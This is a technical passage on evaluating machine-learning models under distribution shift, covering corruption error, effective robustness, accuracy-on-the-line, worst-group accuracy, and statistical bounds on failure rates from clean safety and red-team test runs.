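Suppose the reference network gets 40% of clean photographs wrong, and 50%, 55%, 60%, 70% and 85% in five strengths of fog. A newer network gets 20% wrong on clean photographs and 30%, 35%, 40%, 50% and 65% in fog. Its corruption error is 220/320, or 69%, but its relative corruption error is 120/120, or 100%, because fog adds the same number of percentage points to both networks' error rates at each strength. The lower corruption error reflects the newer network's 20-point lead on clean photographs rather than greater robustness to fog.

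The published figures show the same effect.

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100 | 100 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2 | 88.6 |

ResNet-50 makes 45% fewer errors than AlexNet on clean images and, averaged over the corruptions, 23% fewer on corrupted ones. But corruption adds slightly more errors for ResNet-50 than for AlexNet. ResNet-50's better mCE comes from better general accuracy, and Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that robustness to corruption barely changed between the two designs. DenseNet-121 is a little less accurate than ResNet-50 on clean images but more accurate on corrupted ones, so general accuracy can't explain its better mCE.

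Relative mCE can mislead too. A network that guesses at random is about as accurate on corrupted images as on clean ones, so its relative mCE is about 0, the best possible score. Relative mCE is therefore useful only alongside the clean error. mCE and relative mCE are both averages, so they also hide differences between corruptions. For example, ResNet-50's corruption error is 57 for brightness and 89 for frosted glass.

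### Effective robustness

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) compare two example models. The first is right on 80% of ordinary test images and 75% of shifted ones, and the second is right on 90% and 76%. Although the second is more accurate on both sets, the researchers call the first more robust because it loses only 5 points under the shift, while the second loses 14.

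To separate robustness from general accuracy, they estimate how well an ordinary model would do under the shift. They take many models trained without any special technique for robustness and fit a curve *β*(*x*), the shifted accuracy to expect from a model whose ordinary accuracy is *x*. The curve is a straight line once both accuracies are on a logit scale, which replaces an accuracy *p* with log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Effective robustness is the distance above the curve:

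$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_2(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_1(f)\big)$$

Here acc<sub>1</sub> is accuracy on the ordinary test and acc<sub>2</sub> is accuracy on the shifted one. Suppose ordinary models that score 80% on the ordinary test typically score 68% on the shifted one, and those that score 90% typically score 80%. Then the first model in the example has an effective robustness of +7 points and the second has −4 points.

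A technique can raise effective robustness while making a model worse, if it lowers ordinary accuracy by enough. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy when developers apply the technique to a model *f* and get *f*′:

$$\tau(f')=\text{acc}_2(f')-\text{acc}_2(f)$$

A useful technique should make both numbers positive.

An operator choosing between the two models in the example should normally take the second, because it is right more often in both conditions. Effective robustness is useful for judging whether a training method or a new kind of data has raised out-of-distribution accuracy by more than the model's ordinary accuracy would predict. For example, in experiments by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, CLIP scored about 36 points higher on sketches than an ImageNet network with the same ordinary accuracy, and that lead is its effective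 robustness.

### 204 models in 213 conditions

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions, which gave about a billion predictions. The models included 78 standard ones, 86 that used a technique meant to improve robustness, and 30 trained on much more data than usual. The conditions included seven natural shifts, such as ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A. The synthetic shifts included 38 types of corruption, a change of artistic style and adversarial examples.

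The accuracy of standard models on the original ImageNet test set almost perfectly predicted their accuracy on ImageNetV2. Most robustness techniques left models close to the trend line for standard models. Several produced large gains on synthetic shifts, but those gains rarely carried over. Among the non-standard models, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with robustness to synthetic corruptions and −0.05, or practically none, with robustness to adversarial examples.

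These correlations use averages over many synthetic shifts. Some single corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, predicted accuracy on new datasets better than the averages did, but training on them didn't make models much more robust to those datasets. Results also depend on the natural shift. On ImageNet-R, the set of renditions, combining two techniques based on altered images gave an effective robustness of 11.2 points.

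The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, but the best models trained this way gained only about one or two points on the shifts to new datasets.

| Model | Extra training data | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | Photographs from 11,000 ImageNet categories | 2.1 points |
| ResNeXt | 1 billion Instagram images | 1.5 points |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 300 million images collected by Google | 1.1 points |
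| ResNet-101 | The same 300 million images | −0.23 points |

The last row shows that more training data isn't enough on its own. Taori and colleagues also trained models on as little as a thirty-second of ImageNet, or on fewer of its categories, which changed accuracy but not effective robustness. They suggest that the variety or quality of the labels may matter, though their experiments don't establish this. Gains were much larger on ImageNet-R, up to 29.1 points, but overlap with the training data may account for part of that.

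The tests on video show why relative robustness is necessary. Each model was scored on the frame it handled worst among nearly identical neighbours. Networks trained to resist adversarial examples had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one set of videos. But their average relative robustness, measured for ResNet-50 models, was −8.5 points, so a network without this training would have given more correct answers on those videos.

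Measuring effective robustness also requires a stable trend as a baseline. ImageNet-A doesn't have a single trend because it contains only images that ResNet-50 got wrong. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 score close to chance on it. Among more accurate models, each extra point on ImageNet comes with at least eight on ImageNet-A. A straight line fitted to the weaker models would therefore make every stronger model look extremely robust.

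### If ordinary accuracy predicts the result

The regularity that makes effective robustness measurable is also an argument against OOD testing. If a model's ordinary accuracy determines its accuracy under shift, a developer could skip the shifted test and pick the model with the best ordinary score.

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) give the best evidence that shifted accuracy tends to rise with ordinary accuracy. They trained more than 3,000 models, ran over 100,000 evaluations and plotted shifted accuracy against ordinary accuracy on a probit scale. This scale turns 50% into 0, 84% into 1 and 97.7% into 2, so that differences near 100% aren't squeezed together. An *R*² of 1 means every model lies exactly on a straight line.

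| Training data | Shifted test | Models | *R*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a re-collected version | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | Synthetic fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images | Images from later years | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, after pretraining on ImageNet | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, from scratch | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

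Older methods such as nearest-neighbour classifiers fell on the same lines relating in-distribution to out-of-distribution accuracy as neural networks did. Using a larger model, training for longer or adding more data of the same kind moved models along these lines but not off them.

A simplified case shows how such a line can arise. Take two equally common classes, *y* = 1 and *y* = −1, whose inputs are spread evenly in *d* dimensions around the points *μ* and −*μ*, with standard deviation *σ*. The shift multiplies *μ* by *a*, moves it a distance *b* in a random direction Δ, and multiplies the spread by *c*. For a linear classifier with weights *θ*, working out the two accuracies gives

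$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_2)=\frac{a}{c}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_1)+\frac{b}{c\,\sigma}\cos(\theta,\Delta)$$

where Φ<sup>−1</sup> is the probit scale. The first term is a straight line shared by all classifiers. The second depends on the angle between the classifier and the shift. In thousands of dimensions a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any fixed classifier, so this term almost disappears. Miller and colleagues prove that it shrinks in proportion to 1/√*d*.

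The line depends on the shift being unrelated to the models. If someone chooses Δ knowing what the models rely on, the second term can be large and can differ between models. Changing the backgrounds behind cows and camels has a similar effect, because some models use the background and others ignore it.

Miller and colleagues found exceptions to the linear relationship between ordinary and out-of-distribution accuracy. On Camelyon17, where models look for tumours in tissue images from a new hospital, networks with 95% ordinary accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. For CIFAR-10 images with plain Gaussian noise, the linear fit had an *R*² of only 0.44. This rose to 0.93 when the researchers gave the noise the same statistical structure as the images. That agrees with their theory, but nobody has a reliable way to tell in advance which real shifts will show a linear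 relationship.

Testing on shifted data is still necessary even when models' accuracies on the original and shifted data fall exactly on a line. The line can rank models, but *Agreement-on-the-Line* points out that it can't give their accuracy under shift unless it has been fitted with labelled shifted data. A line through models ranging from 40% to 90% is also little help in choosing between two with the same score, such as the retrained copies of ResNet-50 that D'Amour and colleagues tested.

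### When better models do worse

Under some conditions, the line relating ordinary scores to scores under shift slopes downwards, so the model with the best ordinary score is one of the worst under shift. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) produced this pattern in *Accuracy on the wrong line* by combining wrong labels in the training data with a shortcut.

The researchers first used handwritten digits, which networks had to sort into those below five and the rest. They coloured the digits so that colour partly predicted the label, made some of the training labels wrong, and trained the networks until they fitted every training example, including the mislabelled ones. The shifted test had correct labels and a weaker link between colour and label. Networks that did better on the ordinary test also did better on the shifted one when few training labels were wrong, but did worse on it when many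 were.

The second experiment used satellite images and more than 400 networks. The researchers created a link between the region of the world and the type of object, and corrupted each training label with 50% probability.

| Training labels | Fit to the training data | Relationship between ordinary and shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Complete | Positive |
| Half corrupted | Complete | Negative |
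| Half corrupted | Incomplete, for example because training stopped early | Positive, but weaker |

The likely mechanism is that a network can't fit a wrong label using the features that really determine the answer, because those indicate the right label, so it has to give weight to irrelevant details. This may barely reduce accuracy on familiar data, but a shift that changes those details then changes the answers. For linear classifiers, Sanyal and colleagues prove that under certain conditions the probability that a shift makes a correct answer wrong is at least 1 − *e*<sup>−Γ</sup>, where Γ grows with the number of irrelevant features the classifier uses. In their simulations with some wrong labels, larger training sets raised ordinary accuracy but lowered accuracy under shift, because the number of wrong labels to memorize also grew.

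Corrupting half the labels is extreme, and the researchers planted the shortcuts themselves. The result proves that the line relating in-distribution to out-of-distribution accuracy can reverse. It identifies noisy labels and complete fitting of the training data as warning signs, but it doesn't show how often the reversal happens in practice.

### Tests on which the shortcut still works

Many benchmarks show a clean upward line, which is odd if shortcuts are common. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that the benchmarks are flawed. They derive the conditions a shift must meet to reveal that a model relies on a shortcut, and show that the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading OOD datasets they audited still show the line. Shortcuts presumably still work on those datasets,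 so a model that relies on one passes. The researchers recommend looking for events that break old correlations, such as a pandemic.

"Misspecified" here means unsuitable for detecting shortcuts. X-rays from the hospital where a model will be used are still the right test for an operator, even if every model lies on a line. But that line does not show that the models have no shortcuts.

The existing benchmarks may contain some of the missing evidence. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched them for groups of inputs on which better models do worse. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models for each dataset and recorded which shifted inputs each model got right. A program then looked for the subset of inputs on which shifted accuracy had the most negative correlation with ordinary accuracy.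 To guard against a chance result, they measured the final correlation on models not used in the search.

The largest effect was in chest X-rays from a hospital system left out of training. The correlation was 0.86 over all 71,433 images but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 (77%). In photographs from a wildlife camera at a new location, it was 0.89 over the full set and −0.77 on a subset of 1,000. The effect was much smaller in PACS, a set of images in different artistic styles, where the largest such subset was about 6% of the data.

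Models can show one trend on most of a dataset and the opposite trend overall if a small part has a steep enough opposing trend. Suppose model A scores 75% on the large part and 50% on the small one, while model B scores 73% and 80%. If the large part holds 77% of the images and the small part 23%, B leads overall by 74.6% to 69.3%, although A scores higher on the large part.

A search this wide could find a meaningless subset, so the controls are important. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the inputs that most models got wrong had a correlation near zero, so the program wasn't just collecting hard or wrongly labelled images. The result also held when the search used one family of networks and the check used another. It is less clear what the images in the subsets have in common. In the X-rays, one group of conditions affecting the lining of the lungs appeared in 68% of the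 selected images and 61% overall, a modest difference that a tester can't easily turn into a description of the patients to worry about.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues found no such reversal in models that match images with text, which they used without further training. This doesn't prove that those models are robust, because both sets of images might be new to them, or both might have been in their training data.

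### Predicting accuracy without labels

Labels are often the most expensive part of an OOD test, and several methods are designed to estimate accuracy without them. ATC uses labelled familiar data to choose a confidence threshold, then takes the share of new inputs above that threshold as the estimated accuracy. Another method uses how often different models agree. A third, COTT, compares the mix of labels the model predicts on the new data with the true mix in familiar data.

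In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten of these methods on 29 shifted datasets with 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, they measured how closely the ranking of models by a method's scores matched their ranking by true accuracy, from 1 for a perfect match to −1 for a reversed ranking. They counted a method as effective if this value was above 0.7. The table shows three of the best methods on seven of the datasets.

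| Shifted data | ATC | Agreement | COTT | Effective methods out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C (synthetic corruptions) | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 9 |
| NICO++ (new backgrounds) | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 9 |
| ImageNetV2 (re-collected photographs) | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 5 |
| iWildCam (new wildlife cameras) | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0 |
| Camelyon17 (new hospital) | 0.30 | −0.64 | 0.67 | 2 |
| CelebA (blond men) | 0.39 | 0.16 | −0.83 | 0 |
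| CheXpert (one group of patients) | 0.05 | −0.53 | −0.85 | 1 |

The methods work well on synthetic corruptions, where earlier researchers had mostly tested them, but badly where a tester most needs help. On CheXpert, someone who picked the model with the best COTT score would probably have picked one of the worst models.

Yu and colleagues suggest that overconfidence explains the failures on particular groups. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, most of the blond people in the training data are women. Models tend to label blond men as not blond, with high confidence, so a method that relies on confidence counts these mistakes as correct. As a check, the researchers divided PACS by type of object, which creates groups without a strong shortcut. The predictions worked on these groups, with rank correlations for ATC between 0.74 and 0.88.

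Even with a good ranking, an operator doesn't know whether the best model is right 90% or 60% of the time. *ALSA* (2025) estimates the accuracy itself. Its errors stayed below ten percentage points on every dataset in its main tests, while every method it was compared with exceeded that on at least one. *ALSA* acknowledges that no method can guarantee a correct estimate under all conditions. Concept shift, for example, can't be detected from unlabelled data. These methods are useful for monitoring a system between tests and for deciding which inputs to label first, but they can't replace a labelled sample from the new source.

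### A failing group inside a good average

An average can stay high while a model fails badly on one group of inputs. Worst-group accuracy is the score of the group with the lowest accuracy:

$$\text{WGA}(f)=\min_{g}\,\Pr\big[\,f(x)=y\mid (x,y)\text{ belongs to group }g\,\big]$$

This is still an average within each group, not worst-case robustness.

*CIFA* (2026) audited two image classifiers on three collections of faces, dividing the pictures by combinations of characteristics. On UTKFace, a ResNet-50 was right on 92.34% of all pictures but only 65.91% of those in its worst subgroup, a gap of 26 points that an operator could not ignore. On FairFace, a newer type of network had slightly better overall accuracy than the ResNet-50 (93.04% against 92.78%) but slightly worse accuracy on its worst subgroup (71.43% against 71.74%). These differences are too small to rank the two networks.

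The smaller a group is, the less a model's errors on it lower the average score. *Where Detectors Fail* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of 9,074 news items for testing fake-news detectors, including 2,615 about society and 236 about science. A detector that got every science item wrong could still score 97.4% overall, but would score at most 88.9% if all nine topics had equal weight. The balance between groups can also change after a model goes into use, as *ProME* (2026) notes, and the average changes with it.

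Averaging worst-group accuracies over several attributes can still hide a very bad result for one of them. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) forms four groups for each attribute, such as a demographic one, and finds the lowest accuracy among them. It then averages these minimums over all the attributes.

Testers can also group inputs by how much they resemble the training data. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) did this for patients at new hospitals, using a generative model to measure resemblance. The model being tested performed markedly worse on the dissimilar patients at every hospital, and the usual single score was a weighted average of the two groups' scores. Two hospitals had few dissimilar patients, and the researchers consider the tested model usable there if a detector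 flags those patients. At three other hospitals, a substantial share of patients were dissimilar.

The lowest of several scores is partly due to bad luck. Suppose a model is right on 80% of each of four groups, and the tester has 100 examples from each. The lowest of the four measured scores will be about 76% on average, although no group is worse than the others. One remedy is to find the worst group with half the data and measure the model's accuracy on that group with the other half.

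*Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) shows how to tell whether a group is really weak or came last by chance. It measured how often a model's set of candidate labels included the right one, over many evaluations with four groups. When all groups shared one threshold, the same group came last in 85% to 100% of evaluations, so the weakness was real. When each group had its own threshold, the group that came last most often did so in only 30% to 41% of evaluations, closer to the 25% that an even split would give.

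### What to report

The main result should be a separate score for each shift, next to the score on familiar data. A tester who also reports an overall score should state the weights used to combine the scores. Relative corruption error and effective robustness are suited to comparing training methods and should be reported with the accuracies used to calculate them.

The tester should report each score with the number of inputs and a confidence interval for sampling error. Taori and colleagues and Miller and colleagues both used Clopper–Pearson intervals, a standard method for counts of right and wrong answers. The tester should also list the groups before seeing the results and report the accuracy of every group, including the worst.

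The report should also include people's accuracy on the same inputs. Taori and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were about equally accurate on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, so unrecognizable pictures can't explain the models' lower accuracy on ImageNetV2.

For the vehicle classifier, suppose the tester has also collected 400 photographs in real fog, 60 of them of motorcycles, and that motorcycles turn out to be the worst group. The report might look like this:

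| Condition | Images | Accuracy | 95% interval | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 1,000 | 97% | 96% to 98% | 98% |
| Synthetic fog, one setting | 1,000 | 96% | 95% to 97% | 98% |
| Real fog | 400 | 85% | 81% to 88% | 95% |
| Real fog, motorcycles only | 60 | 65% | 52% to 77% | 93% |

Pooling all 2,400 photographs would give an overall score of 94.6%. The interval for motorcycles is wide, and the lowest-scoring group tends to look worse than it is, so the tester should photograph more motorcycles in fog before settling on a figure.

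## What a clean result proves about the inputs sampled

If a safety team sends a chatbot 520 harmful requests and it refuses all of them, the measured failure rate is zero. The true rate over all requests of that kind may be higher, and the sample size limits how much higher it is likely to be.

### The bound for zero failures

Let *p* be the probability that the model fails on an input drawn at random from the test distribution. It passes one draw with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent draws with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. After a clean run, the tester rules out every value of *p* that would have produced such a run less than 5% of the time. The largest value left solves (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so with 95% confidence

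$$p\le 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

| Draws without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 520 | 0.57% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| About 3 billion | One in a billion |

At one test per second, the last row would take 95 years.

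The 95% means that if a model's failure rate is above the bound, a test of this size will come out clean less than 5% of the time. The probability that the rate is below the bound need not be 95%, because it also depends on what the tester believed beforehand.

The bound assumes that whoever scores the outputs catches every failure. If an automated judge misses half of them, the bound doubles. It also assumes that the tester fixed the number of draws in advance. A tester who wants to show a failure rate below 0.1% while allowing one failure should plan for 4,742 draws. Suppose instead that the tester plans 2,995 draws, extends the test to 4,742 if exactly one fails, and passes the model if there are no more failures. A model that fails 0.1% of the time would pass this two-stage test 7.6% of the time, not 5%.

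### What counts as one draw

ImageNet-C contains 3.75 million corrupted images but only 15 types of corruption. If a model classified every image correctly, applying the rule of three to the number of images would put its failure rate below one in a million. That bound would not extend to a new type of corruption, and testing more photographs with the same 15 types would provide little evidence about how the model handles one.

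To make a claim about new types of corruption, the tester has to count types. Suppose a model passes a type if its accuracy stays above some threshold, and it passes all 15. If the types were drawn at random from a population of corruptions, the 95% upper bound on the share of that population the model would fail would be 1 − 0.05<sup>1/15</sup>, or about 18%. But Hendrycks and Dietterich chose the 15 types themselves, so the test doesn't justify even this bound.

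The same calculation applies to hospitals. A model that works at three randomly chosen hospitals could still fail at 63% of the others, however many X-rays each one supplied. The tester would need 59 hospitals to bring the bound below 5%.

Prompts often come in families too, because benchmark authors write variants of the same request. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey statistics for this. If each family has *m* prompts and the correlation between results within a family is *ρ*, the effective sample size is about

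$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts are equivalent to about 274 independent prompts if they come in families of ten, and about 153 if they come in families of 25. Kaur calls this a first approximation and recommends a statistical model of the dependence for a reported bound. After a clean run, though, the tester has no failures from which to estimate *ρ*. A cautious alternative is to count each family as one draw. For 52 families of ten, this gives a bound of 5.6%, which holds for any correlation within families, as long as the families are drawn independently.

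With language models, responses can be counted as well as prompts, because the same prompt can produce different answers. Kaur cites the documentation for Claude 2, an older Anthropic model. Anthropic tested 328 prompts and reported that four had led to a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. This gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that lead to such a response. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and didn't report how many of those were judged more harmful than the refusal. That figure would be closer to what users experience, because they receive individual responses.

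Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* how much a test can miss by checking only one answer per prompt. They sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models. For each request, they first took the single answer produced by always choosing the most likely next word, then sampled 10,000 answers.

| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
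|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

An automated judge decided which answers were harmful, and with 10,000 chances per request, even a low rate of false alarms would raise the figures in the last column.

Sampling one prompt many times doesn't replace sampling many prompts. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword requests without trying to trick the target model, the probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request, Phi-4's estimated probability was about one in a million, but the worst of 25 rewordings raised it to 19%.

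The unit is larger still when a human expert attacks a model and adapts each prompt to the model's last answer. Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, even if it contains a hundred prompts. A second trial requires a different expert, who starts with nothing carried over from the first.

### How far a clean result should change belief

Kaur also calculates how much a clean result should change someone's mind. The calculation compares two hypotheses: that the model causes harm at some rate *p*, or at half that rate, the kind of improvement that safety reports often claim. By Bayes' rule, the tester multiplies the odds in favour of the higher rate by the likelihood ratio. For no harms in *n* independent prompts, this is

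$$\Lambda_0=\left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^{n}$$

For exactly one harm, it is

$$\Lambda_1=2\left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^{n-1}$$

The table applies both to 520 prompts, the size of the widely used benchmark AdvBench. Kaur reports the size of each shift in bits, and the table converts the sizes to factors and adds each shift's direction.

| Higher rate *p* | Odds of the higher rate after no harms | After one harm |
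|---|---|---|
| 1% | Divided by 13.7 | Divided by 6.8 |
| 0.5% | Divided by 3.7 | Divided by 1.8 |
| 0.1% | Divided by 1.3 | Multiplied by 1.5 |
| 0.01% | Divided by 1.03 | Multiplied by 1.9 |
| 0.001% | Divided by 1.003 | Multiplied by 2.0 |

Someone who considers harm rates of 1% and 0.5% equally likely should give the higher rate a probability of about 7% after a clean run of 520 prompts. Someone who considers rates of 0.01% and 0.005% equally likely should give the higher rate a probability of 49%, barely below the starting 50%. A clean run is informative when harm would have been likely to show up, and 520 prompts would rarely turn up a harm that occurs once in 10,000.

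Kaur finds that a clean run carries more evidence than one observed harm when the higher rate is above 0.133%, and less when it is below. But above 0.267%, one harm in 520 prompts also favours the lower rate, because more than one would be expected at the higher rate. At 1%, for instance, both results favour the lower rate, and the clean run is stronger evidence for it. A clean run therefore outweighs a failure that counts against the model only when the higher rate is between 0.133% and 0.267%.

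The result also depends on the choice of hypotheses. If the alternative to a 1% rate of harm is a model that never causes harm, a clean run of 520 divides the odds of the 1% rate by 186, and a single confirmed harm rules out the alternative. One failure shows that the model can fail but, as Ray and Thakkar (2026) point out in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, it doesn't show how often.

Kaur calculates that a tester needs 458 clean prompts to divide the odds by ten if the higher rate is 1%, 4,602 if it is 0.1%, and 46,049 if it is 0.01%. The largest of the eight test suites in Kaur's review has 2,100 prompts. These suites can therefore support useful claims about common harms, but a clean run provides very little evidence about rare ones.

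A better way of provoking failures can provide more evidence than a longer list of prompts. Suppose an expert campaign would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. One failed campaign then divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. If the campaign would instead break the acceptable model 85% of the time, five failed campaigns divide the odds by only 7.6. Kaur invented these figures as an illustration. Real ones are hard to get because measuring them requires both a model known to have the fault and a model known to be acceptable. Without both, a tester can't tell how much a failed attack lowers the odds that the model is unsafe.

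### Carrying the bound over to deployment

So far, every bound applies to the distribution the tester sampled. One rule carries it over to the deployment distribution without any assumption about the model. Write *Q*(*x*) for the probability of input *x* in the test distribution and *D*(*x*) for its probability in deployment. Let *h*(*x*) be the probability that the model fails on *x*. If *D*(*x*) is never more than Γ times *Q*(*x*), then

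$$\sum_x D(x)\,h(x)\;\le\;\Gamma\sum_x Q(x)\,h(x)$$

The left side is the failure rate in deployment, and the sum on the right is the failure rate in the test. The failure rate in deployment is therefore at most Γ times the failure rate in the test. This holds for any *h*, and so for any model. But *h* has to be the same in the test and in deployment, so the bound doesn't cover concept shift.

Suppose Γ is 10. A clean test of 3,000 draws bounds the test failure rate at 0.1% and the deployment failure rate at 1%. To bound the deployment rate at 0.1%, the tester needs 30,000 clean draws. The failure rate can rise by the full factor of ten. For example, if dense fog appears in 2% of test photographs and 20% of deployment photographs, and the model fails on 5% of photographs in dense fog and no others, its failure rate rises from 0.1% in testing to 1% in deployment.

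The error rate usually rises by less than a factor of Γ because failures are spread over many kinds of input. When the vehicle classifier's camera moved to the foggy valley, dense fog went from 2% of photographs to 50%, so Γ was 25. The error rate rose from 3.7% to 21.5%, or about sixfold.

The rule gives no bound if deployment contains inputs that the test could never have drawn. If snowy photographs appear in deployment but have zero probability in the test, no finite Γ is large enough. A model that fails on every snowy photograph but no others would get the same clean result as one that never fails. If most photographs in deployment are snowy, that model will be wrong most of the time.

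A tester who knows how common the missing inputs are can still bound the overall failure rate by assuming that the model fails on all of them. If 5% of deployment inputs are of kinds the test left out, and the rule gives an upper bound of 1% for the rest, the overall failure rate is at most 6%.

Γ is hard to find because nobody can list the probability of every photograph or prompt. In practice, testers compare the frequencies of broad categories and assume that inputs within each category are distributed the same way in the test and in use. Kaur's measurements suggest that standard safety benchmarks may not resemble ordinary use. Prompts within two such benchmarks had an average similarity of about 0.18, but their similarity to 9,089 real user queries was about 0.06. These figures don't give a value for Γ, and the queries are weak evidence of what attackers send because they came from ordinary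 use.

### Modelling the operating conditions

An operator who knows how often each condition occurs can estimate overall accuracy instead of only bounding it. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of a classifier that is right on 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its measured accuracy is 94% on a test set of 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86% if those numbers are swapped. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy there is 90.7%. A tester could get this figure from either test set by reweighting the cat and dog results to match the German ratio.

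Reweighting works only if the test included every condition that occurs in use. It also changes the precision of the result, because the first tester's figure for dogs comes from 100 photographs, which count for 43% of the reweighted total.

For a self-driving train, the conditions include weather, track, signals and vehicles at crossings, many of which are related. A table with the probability of every combination would be too large to maintain, so Wiesbrock has engineers specify how often each value of each condition occurs overall and describe the main dependencies with simple functions. An algorithm then computes the joint distribution and draws test cases from it.

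Wiesbrock recommends subdividing the conditions until the failure rate is about the same for all inputs within a class, but admits that this can hardly be done systematically. The model also contains only the conditions its authors thought of, so if they left out flooded track, sampling from the model will never produce it.

The average over all conditions may not be the right target either. Wiesbrock imagines a train whose detection system may miss a person on the track at most once in 100 million cases. It misses people with light skin once in ten billion cases and people with dark skin once in 50 million. With equal numbers of each, the average just about meets the requirement, although people with dark skin face twice the permitted rate. The requirement therefore has to hold for each group separately, and by the rule of three, each group needs about 300 million clean draws of its own.

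### Statistical certificates

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) want regulators to use sampling to certify high-risk AI systems. A public authority would first set the highest acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs the certificate covers. The developer would then sample from that range and calculate an upper bound on the failure rate. The system would pass if the bound didn't exceed the limit. This order is sensible because it stops a developer from choosing the limit after seeing the result.

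Their example is a car's emergency braking system held to an aviation limit of one failure in a billion hours. To avoid drawing billions of samples, they use an existing method called RoMA. It makes many small random changes to an input and, for each one, records the model's highest confidence in any wrong answer. It then fits a normal curve to these values and uses the tail to estimate how often the model would give a wrong answer.

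A fitted curve can give a probability far smaller than one over the number of samples, but only if we assume that the curve keeps its shape where there are no samples. Levy and Perl check the fit and transform the data if it is poor. When testers added typing errors to a language model's inputs, the transformed values often still failed the check, so the formal guarantee no longer applied. In one exhaustive comparison, the estimate was still close, at 94.44% against a true value of 94.61%. An error of 0.17 percentage points is small enough for many purposes, but it is 1.7 million times as large as a probability of one in a billion.

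To cover a whole category of inputs, the method averages the results for many inputs and uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the error of the average. For 99% confidence and a margin of one in a billion, this takes about 2.3 × 10<sup>18</sup> inputs, while the zero-failure bound at the same confidence takes 4.6 billion. Testers must also convert any hourly limit to a limit per image. A camera running at 30 images a second takes 108,000 an hour, so if a single mistake could cause a crash, an hourly limit of one in a billion becomes a limit of about one in 10<sup>14</sup> per image.

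Levy and Perl present the braking system as a proof of concept and report no measurements from it. They also state that the certificate doesn't cover out-of-distribution behaviour. The certificate could give a regulator a clear pass or fail on moderate failure rates within a stated range of inputs, but their evidence doesn't support using it for rates as low as one in a billion.

### Importance sampling

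Plain sampling spends nearly all its effort on inputs that the model handles correctly. Importance sampling draws more of the inputs likely to cause failures, then gives each one less weight to correct for this. If *Q* is the original distribution and *G* is the new one, called the proposal, the failure rate is

$$\Pr_{x\sim Q}[\text{failure}]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim G}\left[\frac{Q(x)}{G(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{failure on }x]\right]$$

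Suppose a vehicle classifier fails only on photographs taken in dense fog at night. One in 10,000 photographs is of this kind, and the classifier gets a tenth of them wrong, so its overall failure rate is one in 100,000. In 1,000 ordinary draws, the tester would probably see no failures. If half of the 1,000 draws come from foggy nights instead, the tester will see about 50. To correct for the oversampling, the tester counts each as 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, of a failure. That gives 0.01 failures in 1,000 draws, which matches the overall rate of one in 100,000.

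The method assumes that the proposal can produce every kind of input on which the model fails. If the classifier also fails in snow and the proposal never includes snow, the estimate will miss those failures. The tester also has to know the ratio *Q*(*x*)/*G*(*x*), which requires an exact description of both distributions.

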